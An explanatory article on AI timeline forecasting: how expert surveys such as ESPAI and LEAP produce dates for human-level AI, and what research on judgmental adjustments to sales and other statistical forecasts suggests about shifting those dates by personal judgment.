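# When informal adjustments to expert survey forecasts of AI timelines improve accuracy

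## Expert surveys on AI timelines and what it means to adjust them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often the ability to do everything that people can do. There is no established method for making such forecasts well. People extend measured trends, compare AI with earlier technologies, build economic models, or ask people who work in the field what they expect. The largest and longest-running survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016 among people who published at leading AI conferences.

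The ESPAI forecast that newcomers are most likely to see comes from the 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) combined the answers of 1,714 researchers into a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question is about when this becomes feasible, whether or not anyone has put the machines to work. It excludes tasks where being human is the point, such as serving on a jury, and assumes that science continues without major disruption.

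Suppose someone reads the 2047 forecast in late 2026, just after an AI system has solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The commentator Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that researchers surveyed for ESPAI in December 2024 expected AI to solve a problem of that kind in about 2054. The solution came in September 2026, 28 years early. The 2047 forecast now looks outdated, and the reader is inclined to replace it with 2040 or 2035.

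The survey itself offers ambiguous support for this inclination. In the 2023 wave, the 50% date for solving such a problem was 27 years off, around 2050, which is later than the date for HLMI. Researchers therefore expected this to happen after HLMI, but it has happened first. Perhaps everything on their list is arriving sooner than they thought, or perhaps they misjudged how hard mathematics is for machines and their other forecasts should stay roughly the same. The news alone does not settle which explanation is right, and the two call for very different changes to the HLMI date.

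### The surveys

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues, found email addresses for 92% of them, and reached 18,459 working addresses. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 people answered at least one question between October 11 and October 24, a response rate of 15%. The organizers offered each participant $50 and kept the invitation vague about the subject so that the replies would not come mainly from people with strong views on AI risk. In the journal version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

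The organizers randomly assigned each respondent only some of the questions, so the HLMI date is based on 1,714 answers and the date for each of the 39 specific tasks on about 250. Another 774 people received a similar-sounding question about the full automation of labor and gave dates decades later. The wording has stayed nearly the same from wave to wave, but before 2023 the organizers invited authors from only two of the six venues.

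| ESPAI wave | Respondents | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (first published as 2059) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | none in the organizers' summary |

The one-year discrepancy for 2022 comes from later changes to the code and the data cleaning. The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the forecast wait shortened from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). Over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released to the public, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier.

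AI Impacts published the fourth wave in September 2026, some 21 months after researchers had filled it in. The overview, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has the phrase "sooner than we thought" in its title but gives no HLMI date. The 2023 figure has therefore stayed in use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still gives 2047 as the main survey finding on HLMI. Anyone who starts from 2047 in late 2026 is using what researchers believed three years earlier.

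Since summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has repeatedly surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people selected for their record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. Because many panelists take part in more than one wave, LEAP shows how the same person's forecasts change over time, which the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) does not.

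The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together experts and superforecasters in 2022 to forecast risks to humanity and nearer-term developments, including AI progress. Some of its questions have since resolved, and researchers are now scoring the forecasts.

### A timeline is a curve

The survey produces a cumulative probability curve, F(t), which gives the chance that HLMI will arrive by the end of year t. The 10% year is the year in which the curve reaches 0.10, and the median is the year in which it reaches 0.50. In the 2023 wave these were 2027 and 2047. Taken together, the researchers put a 10% chance on HLMI by 2027, a 40% chance on its arrival in the two decades after that, and a 50% chance on its arrival after 2047 or never. The median is therefore not a prediction that HLMI will arrive in 2047.

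Each respondent supplies three points on a curve. Half of them name the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing; the other half state the probability that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The analysts then fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at the present and has adjustable shape and scale, to each person's three points. They average these curves to get the survey aggregate, so its value for 2047 is the mean of everyone's probability for 2047. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls.

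Averaging respondents' forecasts can produce a forecast that none of them holds. If nine people in ten saw no chance of HLMI by 2027 and the tenth was certain of it, the average would be 10% by 2027. The early part of the combined curve therefore depends heavily on the respondents who expect HLMI soonest. For the same reason, the median of the combined curve may differ from the date that the middle respondent would give.

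The curve also implies that the forecast should change as time passes without HLMI. The 2023 survey gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 ends without HLMI, the chance of HLMI by 2047 falls to (0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 44%. Someone who believed the curve and saw nothing remarkable happen should therefore move the median a little later. Strictly speaking, a person who still gives 2047 as the median after those four years has adjusted the forecast to be earlier than the survey implies.

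Some published medians carry a condition. In the spring 2026 wave of LEAP, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. But these dates apply only if AGI comes before 2100 at all, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying through, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, and the date with an even chance falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is only rough, because the middle answers to two separate questions need not belong to the same person.)

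The 2047 and 2050 forecasts are also for different events, so their average would not be a forecast of either one. LEAP's AGI covers only non-physical work, may cost up to five times as much as human labor, and counts as having arrived when most of the panel agrees that it exists. That is in most respects a lower bar than HLMI, yet LEAP's date is later.

### Baselines and informal adjustments

A baseline forecast is the forecast before anyone adjusts it. Here that will usually be the published result of an expert survey, such as the 2047 median and the curve it comes from. An informal adjustment is a change that an individual makes to the baseline by judgment, without a fitted model, such as moving the median from 2047 to 2040. Calculating a date by putting new benchmark scores into an equation is not an informal adjustment, however good the equation is. When the organizers repeat a survey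 and get a new answer, as when the median moved from 2060 to 2047, the result is a new baseline rather than an informal adjustment.

Moving the median of a forecast does not determine how the rest of the curve should change. If a reader moves the median seven years earlier, to 2040, and shifts the whole curve with it, the 10% year moves from 2027 to 2020, and the forecast now gives a 10% chance that HLMI arrived by a year that passed without it. The reader instead has to keep the early part of the curve roughly where it is and make the middle steeper, which means HLMI is hardly more likely in the next couple of years but a good deal more likely in the 2030s. They may well believe this, but most people who shift a date in their heads have not asked themselves whether they do. It is therefore usually clearer to state an adjustment as a change in probability by a given year than as a change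 in the median.

Readers seem to have reason to try to improve on the survey's figure. Grace and her coauthors point out that the respondents are experts in AI research and may lack skill in forecasting, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes the forecasts as rough estimates. The answers also date from October 2023, so they cannot reflect anything that happened later.

However, the same FAQ also argues that decisions about AI rest on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down, and that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever is deciding. An informal adjustment puts one such person's guess back in. The reader knows the news since the survey closed, which the respondents did not, but also adds their own errors, with no crowd to average them out. The adjustment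 helps if the news improves the forecast more than those errors worsen it, and the only way to find out is to check adjusted and unadjusted forecasts against what happens.

### Accuracy before the event

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has not arrived, so nobody can yet check forecasts of when it will. Even if it arrived in 2036, that would not prove a forecast of 50% by 2047 wrong, because the forecast allowed for earlier arrival. Until HLMI arrives, there are two ways to score forecasts, and they work best together.

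One is to turn the date into probabilities at fixed horizons. "Median 2047" is hard to check, but "10% by the end of 2027" has an answer when 2027 ends. The usual measure for such statements is the Brier score: take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square it, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. Suppose the baseline is 10% and a reader, impressed by the news, raises it to 30%:

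- If HLMI has not arrived by then, the baseline scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 and the adjusted forecast (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09.
- If it has, the baseline scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the adjusted forecast (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49.

The adjustment worsens the score a little if the likelier outcome occurs and improves it a lot if the less likely one does. Which effect matters more depends on the true probability, q. For any stated probability p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, so an adjustment improves the expected score exactly when it ends up closer to q than the baseline was. A shift in the right direction therefore helps as long as it is less than twice the distance from the baseline to q. If the baseline is 10% and q is 20%, any figure between 10% and 30% improves the expected score, and any figure above 30% worsens it.

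Nobody knows q, and a single outcome is a poor guide to it. Suppose q, the true chance, is 25%. The reader's 30% is then much better than the baseline's 10%, but there is still a 75% chance that the event won't happen and the baseline will score better. Judging an adjustment therefore takes many resolved questions, and very few questions about HLMI will resolve soon.

Adjustments can also be tested on milestones, which are specific, checkable AI achievements for which someone collected forecasts. Many milestones come due long before HLMI does. ESPAI covers 39 of them, from folding laundry to writing a high-quality machine learning paper, and 32 of these have appeared in nearly the same words since 2016. LEAP collects forecasts of scores on named benchmarks by named dates. The reader can apply the same sort of shift to these forecasts as to the 2047 forecast for HLMI, then compare the shifted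 and unshifted versions on the questions that have resolved.

A single forecast is informative to score only at dates before or after its median, because at the median a 50% probability gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the milestone has been reached. ESPAI also counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to, so people may disagree about whether a milestone has been reached.

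The choice of milestones also matters. Moving the 2054 date for a Millennium problem earlier would have improved the score on that question, but the example comes to mind because it was a surprise. A fair test includes every milestone on the list, including the tasks that are running late. A good score on milestones is also relevant to HLMI only to the extent that forecasts of the two err in the same way. A forecaster may consistently predict benchmarks too late but be about right on when machines can do every job, if the last few tasks prove especially hard to automate.

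## What happens to accuracy when people override statistical forecasts

Few AI forecasts can be checked yet, but companies that sell goods produce thousands of checkable forecasts every month. Software predicts each product's sales for the next month from its past sales, and staff use their judgment to raise or lower some of the predictions. The actual sales are known a few weeks later. If the company keeps both forecasts, a researcher can calculate the forecast value added, which is the accuracy of the adjusted forecast minus that of the software's baseline on the same questions.

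### Sales forecasts at four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the four, staff adjustments to the statistical forecasts improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy more than small ones, which often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, with staff raising a forecast that was already too high.

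*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the working paper behind the article, describes how the four companies adjusted their forecasts. Three manufacturers, of drugs, food and household products, forecast a month ahead, and a retailer forecast a week ahead. In each company, staff from forecasting, marketing, sales and production met to review the software's forecasts and agree on final ones. The manufacturers' staff changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts, and the retailer's staff changed 8% in one product group and 14% in another. When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast, the median increase was 20% and the mean was 57.5%.

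The table gives the size of the errors before and after the changes, as a percentage of actual sales.

| Forecasts | Number | Mean error, baseline | Mean error, adjusted | Median error, baseline | Median error, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
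| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

When the manufacturers' staff raised forecasts, the median error fell slightly, but a few very bad increases pushed up the mean error. Percentage errors also make increases look worse than they are, because a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of actual sales, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. The gap between raising and lowering forecasts is therefore probably smaller than the mean errors suggest, but staff still went in the wrong direction more often when raising forecasts (34%) than when lowering them (28%).

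Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that the manufacturers' adjustments improved accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Forecasts that staff lowered improved by about 20 points, while those they raised got worse by about 10. If the companies had banned increases, the average gain across all 7,405 forecasts that staff changed would have been about 9 points, more than double the actual gain. Fildes and Goodwin put it at over 20 points, but that figure applies only to the lowered forecasts.

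Fildes and colleagues split the changes into a smaller and a larger half and counted how often each went in the right direction. Among the manufacturers, larger increases did so 74% of the time and smaller ones 55%, while larger decreases did so 79% of the time and smaller ones 63%. The retailer's smaller increases went the right way only 36% of the time. Yet leaving out the smaller half of the changes did not reliably improve accuracy. Large mistaken increases had caused most of the loss in accuracy, and many of the small decreases had been useful.

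### Information, tinkering and hope

Fildes and Goodwin attribute the advantage of large changes to planners making them only when they have a good reason, such as a sales promotion that the software has no data on. A planner who doubles a forecast will have to answer to senior managers if it goes wrong. Small changes often lack such a reason. Some planners make them to hedge on information they don't trust, and others to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, and accept the later ones without changes once they are tired.

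People are also good at finding reasons after the fact. Fildes and Goodwin repeat an example from the writer Nassim Taleb. On the day in December 2003 when news broke of Saddam Hussein's capture, the price of US government bonds rose and then fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg News attributed both movements to the capture. A planner who can explain every small movement in a sales graph will see a reason to adjust the forecast every month.

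This explanation is partly an inference, because the researchers had no direct measure of how good the planners' information was and used the size of the change as a stand-in.

Fildes and Goodwin blame the poor record of increases on people's tendency to be optimistic and on the fact that planners hear about coming promotions from the marketing and sales staff who designed them. They also considered whether planners had predicted the right effect a month too early. If so, the next month's change should rarely have been wrong, but 33% of the manufacturers' changes that followed a wrong-direction change were wrong as well, as were 43% of such increases.

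Another cause of the retailer's results is that its planners often gave as their forecast the amount of stock needed so that shelves would rarely be empty, which is higher than expected sales. In experiments described in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024), people made the same mistake even after being told to give only the most likely level of sales.

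Adjustments are not always too optimistic, however. In an experiment reported in *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal (2015) asked participants to adjust a baseline forecast for a coming promotion, and the participants consistently underestimated its effect. They also paid a lot of attention to how recent the last promotion was and how large its effect had been. One possible reason for the difference is that the participants had no stake in the promotion's success.

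### Managers who adjust too much

Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, studied a pharmaceutical company whose head office in the Netherlands sent software forecasts for individual product lines (stock-keeping units, or SKUs) to local managers in 35 countries. The managers could change the forecasts as they liked, and they changed about 90% of them. The managers' forecasts were at best as good as the software's and more often worse, because the managers put too much weight on their own contribution.

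Franses and Legerstee (2007), in *What drives the relevance and quality of experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts?*, tested whether the managers' input added information to the software's forecasts for 171 combinations of country and product category. The input had a statistically significant positive effect in 85 combinations and a significant negative effect in 12. But the managers gave their information too much weight, and their final forecasts had larger errors than the software's on average. When Franses and Legerstee gave the managers' changes less weight, accuracy rose, as they reported in *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (2011).

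Two habits help to explain the excess. Managers double count information, as when they raise a forecast because last month's sales were exceptional, although the software has already used those sales. They also repeat their earlier adjustments. The size of a manager's change depended about three times as much on the manager's own past changes as on the software's past errors.

Franses and Legerstee also found that smaller changes gave better forecasts, although very large ones sometimes helped. This seems to contradict the results from the four companies, but Fildes and colleagues compared single changes, while Franses and Legerstee compared groups of forecasts by the average size of their changes. A planner who makes one big change for a promotion differs from a manager who habitually departs from the software. In *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts* (2011), Franses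 and Legerstee cite a survey in which 22 of 42 such managers said they did not use the software's forecast as an input at all, and these managers' forecasts tended to be the furthest from it. In this company, a large gap was often a sign that the manager had ignored the software's forecast.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analyzed them in the same way. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Increases were again more likely to do harm, while decreases, particularly large ones, typically helped. The researchers found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked, and more signs that they responded to irrelevant cues. Results varied widely between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing the pooled study, give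 a range from 16.5% to 84.4% for improvements in forecast value added, so the average is a poor guide to any single group of forecasters.

Economic forecasting is closer to forecasting AI timelines, because there are fewer events and judgment plays a larger part. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston article, compared economists' adjusted forecasts with the same models' mechanical forecasts. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, but the economists clearly tended to adjust too much.

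### Broken legs and equal weights

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which overriding a formula is plainly right. The formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in past data, and this one means he will almost certainly not go.

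Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges, who can overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they did so, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, and they were more likely than the weaker judges to use relevant information the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to very striking events.

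An enforced worldwide ban on training large models would be a broken leg for an AI timeline. Respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) assumed that science would continue without major disruption, and a ban would delay high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) even if their other assumptions were right. The effect of most AI news is less clear. An older survey doesn't account for a mathematical problem solved since, just as the formula doesn't account for the broken leg, but people can reasonably disagree about how much the solution bears on HLMI.

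When information is useful but not decisive, it makes sense to combine it with the baseline. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compared statistical models with managers in five business forecasting situations. Combining the two beat both the model and the manager in all five. On average, the combination raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two. They also tested a rule of 50% model and 50% manager, and argued that it was a workable shortcut.

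Averaging works because the model and the manager make different errors. If the model forecasts 80 units, the manager forecasts 120 and sales are 105, the model is 25 too low, the manager is 15 too high, and their average of 100 is only 5 off. Forecasters call it bracketing when two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the outcome. Franses and Legerstee (2009), in *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts*, found that the best weights got closer to equal as bracketing became more common.

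Equal weighting assumes that the manager's forecast is independent of the software's. If planners start from the software's forecast, theirs is not independent, and averaging the two only halves the planners' adjustment. Whether that helps depends on how much too large their adjustments are.

### The condition for improvement

Let e be the baseline's error, the outcome minus the forecast, so that e is positive when the forecast was too low. An adjustment a changes the error to e − a. It improves the forecast if (e − a)² < e², or equivalently a² < 2ae. This holds only if the adjustment goes in the right direction (a has the same sign as e) and is less than twice the size of the baseline's error. The same limit came up earlier for probabilities, with the distance from the true probability in place of the error.

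Adjusting in the right direction but by too little always reduces the error, and adjusting in the wrong direction always increases it, in both cases by the full size of the adjustment. Overshooting can reduce or increase the error. If a forecast is 20 too low, raising it by 30 makes it better, raising it by 40 leaves it equally bad and raising it by 50 makes it worse. In the manufacturers' data, roughly a third of increases were too small, a third too large and a third in the wrong direction. The wrong-direction increases raised the mean error by 44 percentage points. Increases that overshot raised it by 8 points, while decreases that overshot lowered it by 15.

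Nobody knows e in advance, so a forecaster needs a policy that works across many cases. One such policy is to apply only a fraction k, the shrinkage factor, of every adjustment that seems right. The mean squared error over n cases is then

M(k) = (1/n) Σ (eᵢ − k aᵢ)²

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best value:

k* = Σ aᵢeᵢ / Σ aᵢ²

This is the slope from a regression, through the origin, of the baseline errors on the intended adjustments. If k* is 1, the adjustments are the right size on average. If it is 0, they contain no information about the error. (A regression with a constant term would also correct a baseline that is always too high or too low by a similar amount.)

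Substituting k* back in shows that using any k reduces mean squared error by k(2k* − k) times the mean of the squared adjustments. Adjusting therefore beats the baseline only if k is less than 2k*. Applying adjustments in full (k = 1) helps only if k* is more than one half. Halving them helps if k* is more than one quarter, and is better than applying them in full if k* is less than three quarters. The managers in the pharmaceutical company had real information but still made the forecasts worse, which fits a k* between zero and one half.

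Suppose the baseline forecast for each of five products is 100 units, and a planner wants to adjust all five:

| Product | Actual sales | Baseline error e | Intended adjustment a | Error after full adjustment | Error after 40% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | +20 | +40 | −20 | +4 |
| B | 90 | −10 | +20 | −30 | −18 |
| C | 80 | −20 | −20 | 0 | −12 |
| D | 108 | +8 | +10 | −2 | +4 |
| E | 104 | +4 | −10 | +14 | +8 |
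| Mean squared error | | 196 | | 300 | 112.8 |

The planner adjusted in the right direction for three of the five products and was exactly right about product C. Applying the adjustments in full still made the forecasts much worse than the baseline, because the changes to B and E went in the wrong direction. Σae is 1,040 and Σa² is 2,600, so k* is 0.4. Applying 40% of each adjustment cuts the mean squared error from the baseline's 196 to about 113, and applying half would have done nearly as well, at 118.

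A factor fitted to five cases would mostly reflect noise, and any factor looks good on the data used to fit it. For a fairer test, Fildes and colleagues used about 80% of each company's data to estimate the best weights for the baseline and the adjustment, with separate weights for upward and downward adjustments. They then applied those weights to the remaining forecasts, and the table gives the mean errors on these.

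| Forecasts | Baseline | Full adjustment | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6% | 29.8% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2% | 23.6% | 18.9% |

Fitted weights gave more accurate forecasts than full adjustment in all four groups. They helped little with the manufacturers' decreases, which were already about the right size. For the manufacturers' increases, they removed the error that the adjustments had added but did no better than the baseline. Using a single factor for every adjustment would have been a mistake, since halving the retailer's adjustments cut the mean error on increases from 47.7% to 38.5% but raised it on decreases from 23.6% to 27.8%. For HLMI, the closest equivalent to these data is a record of adjustments to milestone forecasts.

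### How far the findings apply to AI surveys

Someone who moves the survey's 2047 median resembles a demand planner, since both change an existing forecast by judgment. The planner finds out within weeks whether the change helped, but may still not learn from it. The four companies' software made past errors hard to look up, and no company kept a useful record of why staff had made their changes. A reader who moved the HLMI date in 2023 still has no outcome to learn from, and may not remember how far they moved it.

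The size of an adjustment is also a weaker sign of its quality for AI timelines than for company forecasts. Large adjustments improved accuracy in the companies because planners had to defend them, but someone can move an AI date by fifteen years in their head without a good reason.

Planners also have information that outsiders lack, such as the dates of next month's promotion, while survey readers mostly have the same news as everyone else. This difference matters less than it may seem, because even public information can improve a baseline that doesn't already include it. The companies' software was updated with new sales figures every month or week, whereas the 2047 median includes no information from after October 2023. On this point, survey readers have a better case for adjusting than planners do. The case is weaker for someone who starts from a more recent forecast, such as the spring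 2026 wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

Adjustments can double count information in both settings. Researchers answered the 2023 survey after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so a reader who shifts the date because of those releases counts them twice. The same is true of any later progress that the respondents expected, since their forecasts already include it. Only the part of the news that would have surprised them is a reason to change the date.

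Another difference is that the survey baseline is itself a judgment. The research on overrides compares people with formulas fitted to long records of the quantity being forecast, and no such record exists for HLMI. The reader therefore has less reason to defer to the baseline than a planner has to defer to a statistical forecast. A poor baseline leaves more room for improvement, but it doesn't make the reader's own guess more accurate.

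Psychologists have studied how people revise an opinion after learning somebody else's, which is closer to the reader's situation. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, then showed them another person's estimate and let them revise. People moved only about 30% of the way toward the advice. Two equally good estimates should get equal weight, so people were giving their own too much. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggest this happens because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. Soll and Larrick found in *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009) that this average combines two responses, because people often kept their own answer unchanged and at other times roughly averaged the two.

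A survey aggregate combines many opinions, so it should get more weight than a single opinion. In *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* (2009), Mannes found that people moved further toward the opinion of a larger group, but still not far enough.

So a reader who adjusts the survey's 2047 to 2040 may have started from a private guess rather than from the survey. Someone who privately expected HLMI in 2037 and moved 30% of the way toward 2047 would also arrive at 2040. The simple average would be 2042. If the reader's errors and the survey's are independent and average out to zero, a 70% weight on the reader's own guess is right only if its expected squared error is less than half the survey's, which few people have grounds to believe. On the other hand, the 1,714 respondents work in one field and read much the same papers, so they probably share some errors, and the survey should get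 less weight than its size suggests. The advice in the experiments was also current, and advice that is three years old should count for less.

In *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?*, published in the practitioner magazine Foresight, Nigel Harvey recommends calculating the average of one's own forecast and a statistical one rather than combining them by judgment. When people do use judgment, he thinks they do better to start from the statistical forecast and adjust it than to start from their own and adjust toward the statistical one. For a survey, this would mean starting from the published curve and looking for reasons to change it.

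The finding that increases do worse than decreases has no clear counterpart for dates. Moving the median from 2047 to 2040 lowers the date but raises the probability of HLMI by any given year, so it could count as either an increase or a decrease. The finding also had causes that came from the sales setting. Planners and their colleagues in marketing wanted sales to be high, whereas an investor may hope that HLMI comes soon and someone who fears it may hope that it comes late. The baseline forecasts also had errors of their own. Those that the manufacturers' staff lowered had been too high by 38% on average, so decreases had a lot to correct. If AI surveys have tended to give dates that are too late, moving those dates earlier will tend to help, whatever the person's motive. The more general warning in the sales research is about shifts toward an outcome that the forecaster, or the people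 around the forecaster, would like to see.

People who adjust AI timelines can make the same mistake as the retailer's planners, who raised their forecasts to keep the shelves full. Someone who thinks preparing for HLMI too late would be much worse than preparing too early may move the date earlier to be safe. Other people may then mistake this decision about how to prepare for an estimate of when HLMI will arrive. It is better to leave the estimate alone and prepare for a date earlier than the median.

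## Reading a survey figure before changing it

People usually want to move the 2047 date because of some piece of news, but the date also depends on how AI Impacts worded the question and how the analysts combined the answers. Over the year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the date for high-level machine intelligence in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI moved 13 years. Wording differences in the 2023 survey produced gaps of 17 and 69 years, and a reanalysis of the same answers moved the date by 26 years.

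### Tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two questions about human-level AI. The HLMI question was about tasks. The other was about the full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

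An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left, so FAOL should arrive at about the same time as HLMI. The surveyed researchers put FAOL 69 years later. They were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so the gap is very unlikely to come from differences between the two groups. The earlier surveys also found a gap, of 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

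Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. And the FAOL group first had to forecast four particular occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), plus a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. That could be a bias or a useful reminder, since people who are asked about "every task" may not picture any task in particular.

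Anyone who thinks high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are the same event can't treat 2047 as AI researchers' forecast for it. Nearly a third of the people who answered either question were asked about FAOL, and their answers led to 2116. Yet most people who cite the survey leave out the FAOL date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. AI Impacts admitted in 2022 that its own headline forecast "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers.

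### Asking for a year or for a probability

The 2047 date also combines answers from respondents who named years and respondents who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues report that those who named years put the 50% chance at 2040 (17 years), while those who gave probabilities put it at 2057 (34 years). The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same pattern.

It is already visible in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. The table gives the median answers that Adamczewski calculated.

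| Event | Asked for a number of years | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 10% chance in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

One half of the sample typically put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 50%, and the other half put it at 30%. A reader who moves the median from 2047 to 2040 after a striking result reaches the date the survey would have given without any news if the organizers had asked everyone how many years HLMI would take.

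Grace and colleagues take these effects as evidence against the accuracy of even the combined forecasts, though they add that averages of many noisy guesses have done fairly well in other fields. Neither form of the question is obviously the right one. A reader's own adjustment is open to the same effect, which is easy to check for. Someone who has settled on 2040 can ask themselves, separately, how likely HLMI is by the end of 2040. If the answer is 35%, 2040 isn't really their median.

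A third date comes from the survey respondents' estimates of how far their own area of AI had progressed toward human level since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, or about 2042. That is close to the HLMI date and far from the FAOL one, but it concerns separate research areas rather than all human work, and it assumes no acceleration.

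### From three answers to one date

The typical answers to the HLMI question are a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. For a respondent who gives these answers, the analysts choose the gamma curve with the smallest average squared difference between its probabilities and the respondent's. A curve with a shape k of 1.5 and a scale θ of 17 years fits well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at the three dates.

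The survey aggregate F for any year t is the plain average of the fitted curves G of all N = 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question:

F(t) = (1/N) Σ G(t; kᵢ, θᵢ)

Every respondent counts equally, and F reaches 0.5 in 2047.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, typically because the curve followed two of a respondent's answers and ignored the 10% or 90% one. In one case the respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. A gamma curve also always approaches 100% over time, so it can only represent a person who thinks HLMI may never come as someone who expects a very long wait. These distortions matter little for the combined forecast, which hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points.

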